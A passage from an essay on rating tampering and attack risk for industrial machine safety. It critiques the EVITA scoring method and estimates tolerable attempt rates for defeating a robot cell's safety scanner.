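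Another weakness is that two competent engineers may give different scores. Abouelnaga and Jakobs point out that the standard sets out what to do but not how to do it. Roettgermann, Blossey and Schuelting (2025), who assess companies against the standard, had to judge a variety of approaches because it doesn't specify exactly how to rate impact or feasibility.

EVITA's rule for combining steps is also crude. If an attacker has to complete several steps, the hardest one determines the rating, so two easy barriers count no more than one. In the robot cell, the designer would get no credit for a second barrier as easy to defeat as the first, even though an intruder would have to defeat both at the same moment.

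A designer can also ask how many attempts the machine could tolerate. The robot cell's allowance is 0.04 dangerous failures a year. If the jacket works in 40% of attempts, one attempt every ten years uses up the allowance. With the scanner, the jacket works in only 0.04% of attempts, so the allowance covers 100 attempts a year. A factory with 200 employees can hardly rule out one attempt in ten years, and someone would probably notice 100 attempts a year. The designer can therefore choose the scanner even though nobody knows how often workers will try such a jacket.

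This calculation depends on a good measurement of the success rate, which a more skilled team might raise by finding a better jacket or a way past the scanner. It also doesn't always give a clear answer. Attempts by a saboteur with a magnetic coil seem as if they could happen once a year or once in a thousand years, and an expensive defence might be worthwhile at one rate and wasteful at the other. The critics are right that no honest estimate can settle such a case. The designer has to decide on other grounds, such as whether an easier attack would achieve the same thing, and reconsider if the attack becomes cheaper.

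Some kinds of interference are frequent enough to count. A controller can record every use of the shift leader's key and every unexplained stop, and a manufacturer with hundreds of cells in use would soon have a rate for each. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to collect evidence of software interventions, which could eventually provide a rate for tampering if manufacturers pooled it. Designers could treat the number of attempts much like a failure rate if it stayed similar from year to year and between factories. If it jumped whenever someone published a new tool, they would have to keep relying on effort and measured success.
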